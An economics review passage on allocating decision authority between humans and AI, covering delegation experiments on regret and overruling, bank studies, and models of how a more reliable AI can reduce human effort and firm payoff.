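Subordinates varied more. Their average effort was close to the best reply to their beliefs, but a large group made no effort and a smaller group made more than was profitable. Depending on the treatment and the role, between 28% and 54% of subordinates' choices were zero. Choosing zero was almost never sensible, since an effort of 5 cost only 0.06 points. A subordinate who expected the principal to be informed 65% of the time would have gained about half a point from that effort.

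Agents chose zero effort about half the time in LOW and PHIGH, the two treatments where the principal's favourite was worth least to them, compared with 39% of the time in PLOW and 28.5% in HIGH. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the model, because β does not appear in a subordinate's effort condition. Agents in PHIGH did expect more effort from the principal than agents in HIGH did, which would justify searching less, but not stopping.

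### Regret and the dislike of being overruled

Fehr and colleagues explain these departures from the model by *regret aversion*, the wish to avoid finding out that a different choice would have paid better. A principal who delegates and then finds the red card has to watch the agent take the blue one. She can be fairly sure that she would also have found the red card if she had kept control, because principals in control searched harder. Keeping control protects her from this regret. If she delegates, she can still avoid it by not searching, and a subordinate agent can likewise avoid the regret of having searched for nothing. A decider who finds nothing regrets not searching more, and to avoid that regret she searches more than is profitable.

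The first evidence comes from what principals did in the round after they delegated. When only the agent had been informed, principals were about 21 percentage points more likely to delegate again than when neither player had been informed. This increase disappeared when both had been informed and the agent had overruled the principal, even though the principal earned exactly the same from the blue card. The result does not prove that feelings were involved, because a player who felt no regret and repeated whatever would have paid best in the last round would behave in much the same way. A questionnaire after the 50-round game provides more direct evidence. On a seven-point scale, principals rated an outcome in which the agent's card went ahead at 5.97 when they were uninformed and 4.59 when they were informed.

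In another test, Fehr and colleagues compared a 25-round version of PHIGH with a game that removed the possibility of overruling, because the subordinate could neither search nor recommend a card. The predicted gains from delegation were nearly the same in both, but principals delegated 67.1% of the time when the agent could not overrule them and 41.3% when he could, even though delegation turned out to be more profitable in the version with overruling. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of overruling, because a principal who kept control in the game without recommendations also lost the agent's help.

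Fehr and colleagues also offered some of the players lotteries with an even chance of winning 6 Swiss francs or losing between 2 and 7. Principals in HIGH or PHIGH were 12% less likely to delegate for each lottery they turned down. People who turned down more lotteries were also more likely to choose zero effort as subordinates. The lottery evidence is the weakest part of the case, because people may refuse such lotteries out of a dislike of risk or loss rather than regret. Fehr and colleagues reply that neither dislike can explain the effort choices, especially the refusal to spend 0.06 points.

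They tested several rival explanations as well:

- To see whether agents were rewarding or punishing the principal's choice, they let a computer's coin flip assign the right to decide in HIGH. The agents' efforts did not differ detectably from those in the ordinary game.
- To see whether deciders searched hard out of generosity, they compared people who played alone with people whose choice also paid a passive partner. The two groups searched about equally hard.
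- To see whether zero effort came from confusion, they looked at what the same agents did when they had control. Agents who chose zero as subordinates searched as hard as the others.

Regret can explain at most part of the reluctance to delegate, since subjects still kept control in nearly a third of decisions in the game without overruling. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a way to separate the benefit a decision right brings from what people will give up simply to have it. A large majority of their subjects valued the right beyond that benefit. A principal may therefore refuse to delegate because she likes being in charge, whether or not anyone would overrule her.

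### A replication and two reforms at banks

*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) retested one result from each of 18 experiments published in two leading journals. The result chosen from the authority experiment was the comparison between the games with and without overruling, and it was one of the 11 that replicated. A reanalysis in *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value* (2022) gives the effect, on a standardised scale, as 0.49 in the original and 0.32 in the replication, which had a sample about 1.8 times as large. The reluctance to be overruled therefore seems real, but perhaps a third weaker than it first appeared. Camerer and colleagues did not retest the findings on effort, which matter more to the theory.

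Evidence on effort outside the laboratory comes from banks, where loan officers can gather soft information about borrowers that does not show up in the accounts. Liberti (2004), in *Initiative, incentives and soft information*, studied a reorganisation at a foreign-owned bank in Argentina between 1999 and 2001, and measured loan officers' effort by surveying the firms that borrowed from the bank. The published version reports that officers who gained authority put more effort into producing and using soft information, and relied on it more in their decisions, than officers who gained little or none. The bank reduced oversight at the same time as it delegated authority. Both changes should increase effort in the 1997 model, so the finding supports the theory but does not separate the effect of delegation from that of reduced oversight.

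Many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority in 2002 and 2003. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that a bank's internal risk ratings then became better predictors of the interest rates it charged and of how the loans turned out. This is consistent with officers investigating borrowers more thoroughly. But the reforms also made officers more accountable for their decisions, as an earlier draft, *The Impact of Organizational and Incentive Structures on Soft Information* (2010), makes clear. An officer who expects blame for a bad loan has a reason to investigate even if his authority has not changed.

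### If the superior is a machine

A firm that lets an AI overrule its staff might lose more of their effort than the 1997 model predicts. In the card game, taking the right to decide away from subordinates reduced their effort by two to three times the predicted amount, and many stopped searching altogether. But every player was human, which may partly explain why the subordinates were discouraged.

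One reason agents were discouraged was that deciders searched too much. Agents expected a principal in control to choose an effort between 59 and 69, while the model predicted 45 or 55. An AI whose reliability is fixed does not search harder when it is given the final say, so an employee who knows its reliability would have no reason to expect extra search from it.

The coin-flip game suggests that resentment of the principal's decision to keep control was not why agents slackened. That removes one reason to expect people to respond differently to a machine, but in the game it was still a person who could overrule them. A machine that discards people's work could have the same effect if regret is what discourages them, but it might not if they mind another human having the last word. A machine that only advises could even increase effort. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, a randomised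 trial at a bank, members of credit committees worked harder when they expected a computerised credit score.

The experiment also gives a reason to separate an AI's right to decide from its reliability. In the model, an agent without the right to decide should raise his effort by 6 points when he expects the principal's effort to be 10 points lower. Agents in the experiment raised theirs by only 1.6. They reacted strongly to losing the right to decide but weakly to how well informed they thought the principal was. If people responded to an AI in the same way, giving it the final say would greatly reduce their effort, while making it more reliable afterwards would reduce their effort less than the model implies. The true response may be larger than the measured one, though, because Fehr and colleagues did not pay participants to report their beliefs accurately, and careless answers would make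 effort look less sensitive to beliefs than it was.

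## An AI in the superior's place: who should decide

Athey and colleagues keep the projects, payoffs and order of moves from the 1997 model but replace the superior's own search with an AI. The AI is free to use, and its reliability, E, is fixed and known to the human agent.

Athey and colleagues give several reasons why a machine might make a good decision maker. An employer who pays for results has to compensate a risk-averse employee for bearing risk, whereas software need not be risk-averse. Once built, software also needs no incentive to put in effort. But someone has to translate the owner's aims into a form a computer can use, and the available data may leave out things that matter. Besides the hiring manager, their main example is the driver of a partly self-driving long-haul truck. He may want to speed, or to detour through a friend's town for lunch, but he may also handle unusual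 roadworks better than the AI.

The model is mathematically the same as the older one with the superior's information held fixed. AI authority corresponds to a superior who keeps the right to decide, and human authority corresponds to delegation, so the payoffs of 68 and 74 at E = 0.5 are unchanged. The superior's own reaction has no counterpart here, because the AI's E is the same under either arrangement.

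The AI in this model has no aims of its own, so giving it the final say has the same effect as letting the owner keep the right to decide and follow the AI whenever it finds something.

### The allocation rule

Let eₐ be the human's effort under AI authority and eₕ his effort under human authority. The principal's payoffs are the superior's from the older model:

- AI authority: EB + (1 − E)eₐαB
- Human authority: eₕαB + (1 − eₕ)EB

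The agent's payoffs and effort conditions are also unchanged: (1 − E)b = g′(eₐ) and (1 − βE)b = g′(eₕ). He therefore never searches harder under AI authority. Athey and colleagues compare him to a driver who may "fall asleep at the wheel".

Both of the principal's payoffs contain EB, which is what she would get from the AI if she had no employee. The human's search adds (1 − E)eₐαB to this under AI authority and eₕ(α − E)B under human authority. She should therefore give the AI the final say when

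(1 − E)αeₐ ≥ (α − E)eₕ.

On the left, the human's findings count only when the AI has found nothing, and each is worth a share α of her best payoff. On the right, he succeeds more often, but each success replaces the AI's contribution, worth EB on average, with the option he prefers, worth αB.

If E is at least α, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the AI should decide, just as Aghion and Tirole's well-informed superior should. With α = 0.9 and an AI that succeeds 95% of the time, a manager with the final say would choose an effort of 0.42, and the firm would expect 92.9. It would expect 95 from the AI alone, and about 95.2 if the manager stayed on under AI authority.

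### Where the right should change hands

When E is below α, the answer depends on how much effort the human withdraws. With the cost of effort at e²/2, eₐ is (1 − E)b and eₕ is (1 − βE)b. The b cancels, and the rule becomes

(1 − E)²α ≥ (α − E)(1 − βE).

Multiplying out and dividing by E gives an explicit test for AI authority:

1 − 2α + αβ + E(α − β) ≥ 0.

In the standing example, the left-hand side is −0.35 + 0.4E, which equals zero at E = 0.875. At that value, the firm expects 88.6 whoever decides. The manager should have the final say when E is lower, and the AI should have it when E is higher.

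Even when the AI is a much better searcher than the manager, the firm can do better by giving the manager the final say. At E = 0.7, the AI alone would earn the firm 70. The manager alone would earn it 46.8 if he worked as hard as he would with the right to decide. Yet the firm gets 80.4 if the manager has the final say and 76.5 if the AI does. Athey likewise told Miller that even where the AI decides better, "you might still want to let humans be in charge", because it motivates them to pay attention.

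The threshold depends heavily on how closely the manager's favourite matches the firm's:

| α (with β = 0.5) | The AI should decide if E is at least |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | any value |
| 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1 |

A firm that puts α at 0.7 when it is really 0.8 would give the final say to AIs that succeed only a quarter of the time, when it should require a success rate of two thirds. Few firms could measure α that precisely. The test also implies that the AI should decide at every level of reliability if β is at least as large as α, because an agent who is nearly as happy with the firm's favourite as with his own reduces his effort only slightly when he loses the final say.

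A firm need not choose one arrangement for every situation. Athey and colleagues note that the right to decide can depend on anything everyone observes. A haulage firm could let the AI prevail on open motorway, where its E is high, and the driver prevail at roadworks, where the AI's E is low.

The calculation assumes that a human who has the final say but knows nothing accepts the AI's pick. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot in which an inspections department gave its inspectors two algorithms. Both predicted substantially better than the department had before, but decisions did not improve. The inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to serve other aims of the organisation, and their overrides did not improve outcomes. If people override without knowing more, human authority is worth less than the formula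 implies, and the AI should take over somewhat below 0.875. But if the inspectors were serving aims that the department really had, the algorithms were designed for an incomplete goal, which is a reason to be slower to give the AI authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), which restates the result of Athey and colleagues, found only nine pieces of direct evidence on decision authority in the research it collected.

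### An inverted ratio in the working paper

The working paper that Athey and colleagues issued in January 2020 also treats a more general cost of effort, g(e) = e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), whose marginal cost is e^γ. A higher γ (gamma) makes effort less responsive to reward. For this case the paper prints the ratio of the two efforts upside down:

- Printed: eₕ/eₐ = ((1 − E)/(1 − βE))^γ
- Following from the effort conditions: eₕ/eₐ = ((1 − βE)/(1 − E))^(1/γ)

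The printed ratio can never exceed one, although the paper has just shown that eₕ is at least as large as eₐ. The paper uses this ratio to derive that, for γ = 1, the AI should decide if 1 ≥ αβ. That condition always holds because neither α nor β exceeds one, which would mean that no firm should ever leave the final say with a human. The correct ratio gives the test above, which the running example fails whenever E is below 0.875.

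The correction also reverses the role of γ. A high γ strengthens the case for AI authority, whereas the working paper concludes that the AI should decide as long as γ is not too high. The exponent 1/γ in the corrected ratio is the *responsiveness of effort*, ε (epsilon), which is the percentage change in effort when the reward for being informed changes by one per cent. If γ is high, ε is low, so the human works almost as hard without the final say. In the standing example ε is 1. If it were below about 0.29, the AI should have the final say even at E = 0.5.

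For γ = 1 and b = 1, the working paper later gives the benefit of AI authority over human authority as (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B. This is actually the difference in the marginal value of E under the two arrangements, and it holds only if β = 1. In that case, the difference in payoffs is E(1 − E)(1 − α)B, which is never negative because a human who does not mind being overruled works just as hard under AI authority. The paper's general rule is still correct.

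### Does an informed AI choose what its owner wants?

The case for giving the AI the final say depends on the AI picking the owner's favourite project. Suppose instead that its pick is worth 95 to the firm, while the manager still gets 0.4 from it. The term α − E in the rule becomes α − 0.95E, and the threshold in the running example rises from 0.875 to about 0.94. If the AI's pick is worth only 90, the same as the manager's favourite, the threshold is 1, and no imperfect AI should have the final say. The firm then gains nothing when the AI overrides an informed manager, and it loses some of his effort.

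Hiring software could easily fall short by that much. If managers favour applicants who look like them, as in Miller's scenario, an AI trained on their past decisions will probably learn the same preference. To train a less biased one, the firm may have to run experiments, such as adding candidates from historically black colleges and universities whom it had not considered before. An AI that copied the managers perfectly would pick the same applicant as they would, whoever had the right to decide. That right would matter only after the firm had paid for better data.

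An AI that suits people in general can also serve a particular owner badly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a user who can hand a choice to a generative AI, and separates two losses that can result. The first comes from the AI's bias relative to what would be best for the average person, and the second from its failure to adapt its choice to the individual user. A firm with unusual hiring needs could suffer the second loss even if the AI has no bias on average.

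Owners may not know how large such losses are. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that models like Aghion and Tirole's assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which they consider unrealistic for AI systems. They ask when an owner unsure of both an AI's values and its accuracy should let it choose for her. She should hand over every decision she might face only if she expects that learning what the AI believes and values would lead her to share its preferences between any two courses of action. They think AI systems will rarely meet this standard.

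Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In an example from the paper, the owner thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and someone will offer her a bet on it at a price she does not yet know. The AI will forecast either a 60% or a 40% chance. She believes its forecast is always on the correct side of 50% but too cautious, so that rain is certain when it says 60%. She should let the AI decide whether to take the bet, whatever the price. She would still disagree with some of its choices, because after a forecast of 60% it would refuse an expensive bet that she would then be sure of winning.

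This supports assigning the right to decide case by case. But Herrmann and colleagues also point out that a more capable AI has options the owner lacks, as well as better judgement, and may get into situations she would never have met, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. Its record on her old problems may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do for her. Their framework also includes no employee who might stop searching, so an AI that passes their test could still be the wrong holder of the final say in a firm that depends on human effort.

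The AI's reliability may be as uncertain as its alignment. In Athey and colleagues' model, the firm and the manager know E from the start, but a real firm has to estimate it from the AI's results. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that continually adjusts an AI's authority as evidence about the AI accumulates. Such a policy would avoid committing the firm to an early mistake about E, but it would create a difficulty in the authority model, where the manager's effort depends on who he expects to decide. A manager who expects to lose the final say next month may already have less reason to learn to judge applicants well.

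### Automation when the manager already knows

Effort is scarce in the model of Athey and colleagues. In a second group of models, the human already has the information, and the difficulty is getting him to use or share it in the principal's interest. *Behavioural feasible set* cites the economist Wouter Dessein's result that delegation to an informed party is efficient only when that party's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

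Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2024), in *Strategic automation and decision‐making authority*, apply this approach to a carmaker. An executive has to decide how far to favour a new electric-car division over the existing petrol-car division, for example when dividing the research budget. The manager of the electric division knows, without any effort, how much conditions in his market have changed, but he cares less than she does about the other division's profits. She can decide without his information or let him decide despite his bias.

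The machines in this model take over routine tasks such as assembly and make no decisions. An automated task produces the same output whether or not the executive's decision suited the division. Dogan and colleagues find that if the executive decides, she automates the electric division, because her ignorance of its conditions then does less damage, but if the manager decides, she automates the petrol division to protect it from his bias.

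More automation strengthens the case for the executive to keep the decision. Let w be the weight the manager gives to the other division's profits, compared with 1 for his own. The executive should keep the decision if she can automate at least a share 3 − 1/w of one division's tasks, which is one half when w = 0.4. She should always keep it if w is below a third and always delegate it if w is above a half. Automating the work below a middle manager makes his knowledge less valuable, so he can lose authority even if no machine does any part of his job.

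The executive could also ask him for a report that she cannot verify. This makes keeping the decision more attractive, and automation then changes who should decide only when w is between 0.6 and about 0.7. But his reports become vaguer as she automates more, because automating the electric division makes her want to favour it less. The two then disagree more, and he has more reason to distort what he tells her.

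Machines thus move authority upwards in both models, but for different reasons. In Athey and colleagues' model, the AI replaces the manager's knowledge, and overruling him makes him stop acquiring any. Dogan and colleagues' machines make his knowledge matter less, and the drawback is that he communicates it less clearly. A firm could have both problems at once, but neither model includes both.

A single number E also does not capture how people and machines may learn different things. In the authority model, the AI and the human search for the same facts, and either could find all of them. Li, Li and Zhang (2026), in *AI v.s. Humans as Managers*, instead model a firm that can choose either a human or an AI to supervise a worker whose burden of effort changes over time. The human manager can adapt to what he sees on the spot, while the AI manager can use only public information.

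### When people believe the AI

Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, asks how much having the final say adds to an AI's recommendation. He builds on a theory by the economist Eric van den Steen, who defined strategy as the smallest set of choices needed to guide an organisation's other choices well. In the model, several managers each make one decision, and the decisions have to fit together. A strategist, human or AI, can either control a decision or only announce what it should be. If the strategist only announces, the manager follows the announcement with a certain probability, which Gans calls agreement.

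His two examples show why this probability matters. In the first, about planning a supply chain, the AI is 90% confident of its choice, the manager is 80% confident of his, and the manager follows the AI's advice 85% of the time. If these confidence levels are accurate, giving the AI control helps only in the 15% of cases where the manager would have ignored its advice. It raises the chance of a correct decision by 10 percentage points in those cases, or 1.5 points overall. In the second, about entering a new market, the AI is 70% confident and the manager 60%, but the manager follows its advice only 40% of the time, so giving the AI control adds 6 points overall. Gans calls this a control paradox, because giving the AI formal authority helps least where its analysis is strongest and people believe it.

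Gans expects formal control by an AI to be most useful when it has an intermediate amount of data. With little data, the AI has nothing useful to impose, and with plenty, it can persuade people instead. He therefore suggests giving an AI formal control, under human oversight, only in the middle range. Where data are abundant, he suggests that people keep formal control for accountability and the AI work by persuasion. Gans presents the paper as a thought experiment and says that its division between analytical machines and intuitive people draws on stereotypes, so the case for AI control in the middle range depends on how well that division holds.

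This advice appears to contradict the rule of Athey and colleagues, under which a very reliable AI should get the final say. The two models differ over why a person rejects the AI's choice. Gans's managers want the project to succeed but doubt that the AI is right, so evidence can persuade them. In the authority model, the AI's reports are verifiable, and an informed manager with the final say can be quite sure that the AI's candidate is the best one for the firm. He still hires his own favourite, because he gets 0.8 from that applicant and 0.4 from the AI's. A firm deciding whether its AI needs formal authority should therefore find out whether its managers reject recommendations they believe are correct.

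## When a more reliable AI lowers the principal's payoff

In the model of Athey and colleagues, a firm can end up worse off if it replaces its AI with a better one and does not change who has the right to decide. This happens for the same reason that a superior can gain from knowing less.

### The effect of a small improvement

Under AI authority, the firm's payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If E rises slightly and the human's effort stays the same, the AI succeeds in a few more cases. In each of these, the firm gets B instead of the αeB it could expect from the human's search. The direct gain is therefore (1 − αe)B per unit of E, which is never negative.

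But his effort falls as E rises. His reward for being informed is (1 − E)b, so a small increase Δ in E cuts it by Δb, or a fraction Δ/(1 − E). Effort falls proportionally by ε times that fraction, so e drops by εeΔ/(1 − E). Each unit of effort was worth (1 − E)αB to the firm. Multiplying the drop in effort by this value cancels 1 − E and gives a loss of αeεB per unit of E.

The full effect of a small improvement, again per unit of E, is the gain minus the loss:

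B[1 − αe(1 + ε)].

The firm's payoff therefore falls exactly when

αe(1 + ε) > 1.

In the standing example with no AI, the manager's effort is 0.8 and ε is 1, so the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. Installing an AI with E = 0.1 and giving it the final say would raise the firm's payoff from 72 to 74.8 if the manager searched as hard as before. But his effort falls to 0.72, which lowers the payoff by 0.9 × 0.08 × 90, or about 6.5, to 68.3.

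Athey and colleagues state their result the other way round, as a guarantee of no harm. Their Proposition 1 holds that the principal always prefers a more reliable AI if α is low enough, or if

g′(e)/[g″(e)(1 − e)] ≤ 1,

where e is effort under AI authority and g″(e) is the rate at which marginal cost rises with effort. The responsiveness of effort, written in terms of the cost function, is ε = g′(e)/[e g″(e)]. Replacing g′(e)/g″(e) with eε turns their inequality into e(1 + ε) ≤ 1. At α = 1 this is the exact opposite of the harm condition. At lower values of α it asks for more than the firm needs, because harm then requires e(1 + ε) to exceed 1/α, which is 1.11 when α is 0.9. As for α being low enough, the standing example needs 0.625 or less under AI authority.

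### The condition when the human decides

Under human authority, the firm's payoff is eαB + (1 − e)EB. A small rise in E now helps only when the human has found nothing, so the direct gain is (1 − e)B. His reward for being informed is (1 − βE)b, and it shrinks by βb per unit of E. His effort therefore falls by βb/g″(e). Each find that he no longer makes costs the firm αB but leaves it with the AI's chance E of getting B, a net loss of (α − E)B. The payoff falls exactly when

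(α − E)βb/g″(e) > 1 − e.

Once E reaches α, the left-hand side is zero or negative, and further improvements always help.

Proposition 1 also covers this case. Since b equals g′(e)/(1 − βE), the left-hand side is eε multiplied by β(α − E)/(1 − βE), a factor that never exceeds one. Harm under human authority therefore also requires eε to be greater than 1 − e. If the inequality in the proposition holds at every E, it rules out this condition, because effort under AI authority takes every value from its starting level down to zero, including every level that human authority can produce.

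Giving a human the final say does not always reduce the risk that a more reliable AI will hurt the firm. At α = 0.6, the first improvements to an AI help the firm slightly if the AI has the final say and hurt it slightly if the manager does, because an AI that the manager can overrule contributes less. However, that firm should give the AI the final say at any level of reliability, so it would face this loss only if it had wrongly given the final say to the manager.

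### What it takes for harm to occur

A more reliable AI lowers the principal's payoff only if the human already succeeds often, makes choices that suit the principal, and works much less when the reward shrinks. If the human rarely finds anything, the principal loses little when he works less. The same is true if the principal hardly values what he finds. And if he works from habit or pride, he won't work less whatever the AI does.

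Under AI authority with α at 0.9, a more reliable AI can lower the principal's payoff only if the human's success rate is above 56% when ε is 1, 74% when ε is 0.5, or 89% when ε is 0.25.

The shape of the cost of effort matters more than these figures suggest. With a cost of e²/2, raising e from 0 to 0.5 halves the manager's chance of failure and costs him 0.125. Halving it again, by raising e to 0.75, costs another 0.156, but the next halving, to 0.875, costs only 0.102. A better AI can lower the principal's payoff only where the cost of removing a given share of the remaining failures falls as effort rises, as it does here. Cutting the failure rate by one per cent of its current level costs (1 − e)g′(e)/100, which falls as e rises exactly when g′(e) > (1 − e)g″(e), or equivalently eε > 1 − e. If every halving costs at least as much as the one before, a better AI never lowers the principal's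 payoff, whoever decides.

In many kinds of work, the last few errors are the hardest to find, so a quadratic cost describes the search poorly. The usual assumption that marginal cost grows without limit as e approaches one is not enough to determine whether a more reliable AI can lower the principal's payoff. Marginal costs of e/(1 − e) and −ln(1 − e) both satisfy that assumption, but the first never produces this harm, while the second can once e exceeds about 0.63. The model therefore allows for the harm, but a firm would have to know a good deal about how its employees' search costs rise before expecting it.

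### Why identical goals do not prevent it

Athey and colleagues point out that the principal can lose from a better AI even when α = 1. Suppose that β = 1 as well, so the firm and the manager want the same applicant. Then it doesn't matter who has the final say, and all that matters is whether anyone finds that applicant. In the standing example with these values, the chance that someone does is 80% with no AI. It falls to 69% when E is 0.375 and returns to 80% only when E reaches 0.75. The loss is larger than when the firm and the manager disagreed, because the firm now values the manager's finds at 100 instead of 90.

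The manager and the firm agree about the applicant, but only the manager bears the cost of searching. Working alone, he stops at 0.8, though the firm would like him to go on. With the AI, he can do less and still have a fair chance of getting the applicant he wants. At E = 0.375, his payoff after the cost of effort rises from 0.32 to 0.425, while the firm's falls from 80 to 69. If he cared about the firm's 100 as much as the firm does, he would not let the chance of success drop.

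The argument assumes that the firm gains nothing from the effort the human saves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited capacity who decides how much of it to spend on each project. When the AI improves, she spends less on each project and completes more of them, and joint output rises as long as she judges the AI's capability correctly. A recruiting manager with forty vacancies may behave like this worker, while one who has a single vacancy and would rather go home early behaves as Athey and colleagues assume.

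In Qi and Wang's model, a better AI can reduce joint output when the worker overrates it, because she then cuts her effort too much. Mistaken beliefs also matter in the authority model, because the manager's effort depends on what he believes E to be. If an AI has the final say and its true E is 0.5, the firm gets 68 when the manager knows E. If he thinks E is 0.8, his effort drops to 0.16 and the firm gets 57.2. If he thinks E is 0.2, his effort is 0.64 and the firm gets 78.8. Qi and Wang likewise find that a firm can sometimes profit when workers underrate its AI. An improvement the manager never notices therefore cannot hurt the firm, because his effort stays the same and only the direct gain remains.

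### The standing example from no AI to a perfect one

The table follows the firm's payoff as reliability rises, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5 again.

| E | Effort, AI decides | Firm's payoff, AI decides | Effort, manager decides | Firm's payoff, manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 72.0 | 0.80 | 72.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 68.3 | 0.76 | 70.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 66.1 | 0.72 | 70.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 65.3 | 0.68 | 70.8 |
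| 0.4 | 0.48 | 65.9 | 0.64 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 68.0 | 0.60 | 74.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 71.5 | 0.56 | 76.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 82.9 | 0.48 | 84.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 90.7 | 0.44 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100.0 | 0.40 | 96.0 |

If the AI has the final say, the payoff is 100E + 72(1 − E)². It falls to a minimum of 65.3 when E is about 0.31 and returns to 72 only when E reaches 0.61. If the manager has the final say, the payoff is 72 − 16E + 40E². It falls to a minimum of 70.4 when E is 0.2 and returns to 72 when E reaches 0.4.

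Giving the manager the final say over the same AI removes most of the firm's loss. At the point where AI authority does worst, the firm is 6.7 below where it started, compared with about 1.2 if the manager decides. His effort falls more slowly when he has the final say because, with β at 0.5, he loses only half as much of his reward. Starting from no AI, the direct gain per unit of E is 28 if the AI decides and 20 if the manager does, but the losses from reduced effort are 72 and 36.

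If the AI is perfect (E = 1), the firm always does best by giving it authority. The firm then gets its favourite every time, which is the most it can get, even though the manager makes no effort. If the manager has the final say instead, the firm gets 96, because he still searches a little and hires his own favourite 40% of the time.

Because the payoff falls before it rises, a trial of a weak AI can mislead a firm. A firm that installs an AI with E = 0.1, sees its results worsen, upgrades to E = 0.2 and sees them worsen again might reasonably abandon the project. But with the manager in charge, an AI with E of 0.4 or higher would have left the firm better off than it was at the start.

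### Worse at the margin, worse than nothing, worth degrading

It is one thing for a slightly better AI to hurt and another for an AI to be worse than none. A firm that should deliberately weaken an AI it already owns is in a different position again. With a cost of e²/2, the thresholds for the two kinds of harm are:

| | A small improvement hurts while E is below | The AI is worse than none while E is below |
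|---|---|---|
| AI decides | 1 − 1/(2αb) | 2 − 1/(αb) |
| Human decides | [b(1 + αβ) − 1]/(2βb) | [b(1 + αβ) − 1]/(βb) |

If the threshold is zero or negative, no such range exists. With this cost function, b is also the human's success rate when he works alone. At α = 0.9, a more reliable AI can lower the principal's payoff under AI authority only if that rate is above 56%. Under human authority, with β = 0.5, the rate must be above 69%.

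Athey and colleagues set the human's success rate, b, to 1 and get thresholds of 1 − 1/(2α) and 2 − 1/α when the AI decides, and α/2 and α when the human does. At α = 0.9, an AI would have to succeed about nine times in ten to leave the firm better off than having no AI. The working paper's illustration is close to the worst case for the AI, because a person with b = 1 never fails on his own and an imperfect AI can help only by giving the firm 100 instead of 90. If he succeeds 80% of the time, the thresholds for beating no AI fall to 0.61 and 0.4.

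Neither threshold settles what to do with an AI that falls below it. Giving the final say to an AI with E = 0.5 yields a lower payoff than having no AI, but a small improvement in the AI would help, and weakening it to 0.4 would reduce the payoff from 68 to 65.9. Athey and colleagues write that the principal may prefer to reduce an imperfect AI's reliability to encourage more effort. In their example and in this one, the payoff has a single low point as reliability varies, so if the firm reduces reliability at all, it should switch the AI off. It would do better still to keep the AI and give the manager the final say, which yields a payoff of 74.

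Partly weakening the AI makes sense when the manager's effort collapses at some point instead of shrinking gradually. Suppose the manager either searches thoroughly, with an 80% chance of success at a cost of 0.32, or does not search at all. If the AI has the final say, he searches only if E is at most 0.5. At 0.5 the firm gets 86. Just above it, he stops searching and the firm gets little more than 50. A firm with an AI at 0.7 could therefore raise its payoff from 70 to 86 by limiting the AI to 0.5. Many subordinates in the card game of Fehr and colleagues did stop searching altogether, so the case is plausible. Even here, the firm could also get 86 by leaving the AI at 0.7 and letting the manager decide, because he would then search.

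The manager must also believe that the firm will use only the weakened AI. Once he has done his searching, the firm would like to consult the best AI it has. If it kept the stronger version in reserve, he would doubt that it would leave that version unused, just as he would doubt a superior who promised to spend her afternoons playing golf instead of looking into projects herself. Buying only the weaker system would be more convincing.

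A firm that pays for reliability should invest less than it would if the manager's effort were fixed, whether or not a better AI would harm it. At E = 0.7 under AI authority, raising reliability to 0.8 would add 7.8 to the payoff if the manager's effort did not change, but it adds 6.4 because he reduces his effort. When a better AI still raises the payoff, as it does here, Athey and colleagues' advice to reduce investment is sound, but the stronger advice to weaken an existing AI would be wrong.

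In a field experiment reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each on the applicants' mathematical ability, for which he had test scores. He randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort and were less accurate than those with the worse one. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and 74.4% with one that was right 85% of the time. On these figures, recruiters did very slightly worse with the better AI than with the worse one, but better with either than with none, and the firm would have done best by following the better AI without any recruiters. Collins doubts that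 the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more confident about the difference in effort. He also notes that the two AIs were described differently, so the recruiters may have been responding to praise for the AI as much as to its accuracy rate.

Dell'Acqua's model, like the example of Athey and colleagues, assumes that a person who makes the effort is always right. Accuracy is then perfect with either a useless AI or a flawless one, and lower with an AI in between. He notes that if effort improved accuracy without making it perfect, the accuracy curve would be less symmetrical, and accuracy would be higher with a flawless AI than with a useless one. The recruiters in his experiment, who were right 72% of the time without help, were much closer to this second case.

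### Counting the effort the human saves

A fall in the firm's payoff need not be an overall loss, because the human does less work. We can add the firm's and the human's payoffs if B and b are measured in the same monetary units. We do this for the case of identical goals, α = β = 1, with a quadratic cost.

The firm's payoff changes at the rate B(1 − 2e) as E rises. The human's changes at the rate (1 − e)b, the value of an AI success in the cases where he would have found nothing. The effort he saves adds nothing further at the margin, because he had already chosen e so that the last bit of effort cost him exactly as much as it brought in. The total therefore falls when

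B(2e − 1) > b(1 − e).

If the manager succeeds 80% of the time, the total falls as long as the firm's stake is more than a third of his. At 60%, it falls only if the firm's stake is more than twice his, and at 50% or below it never falls. The firm's stake in a good hire will usually be many times the manager's, so counting his saved effort seldom turns the loss into a gain unless his success rate is only just above 50%.

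If one person received both B and b and also did the searching, a better AI could never make her worse off, because she could work as hard as before and keep the direct gain. The loss in total payoff arises because the manager was already putting in less effort than would be best for the two of them together, and the AI leads him to put in even less.

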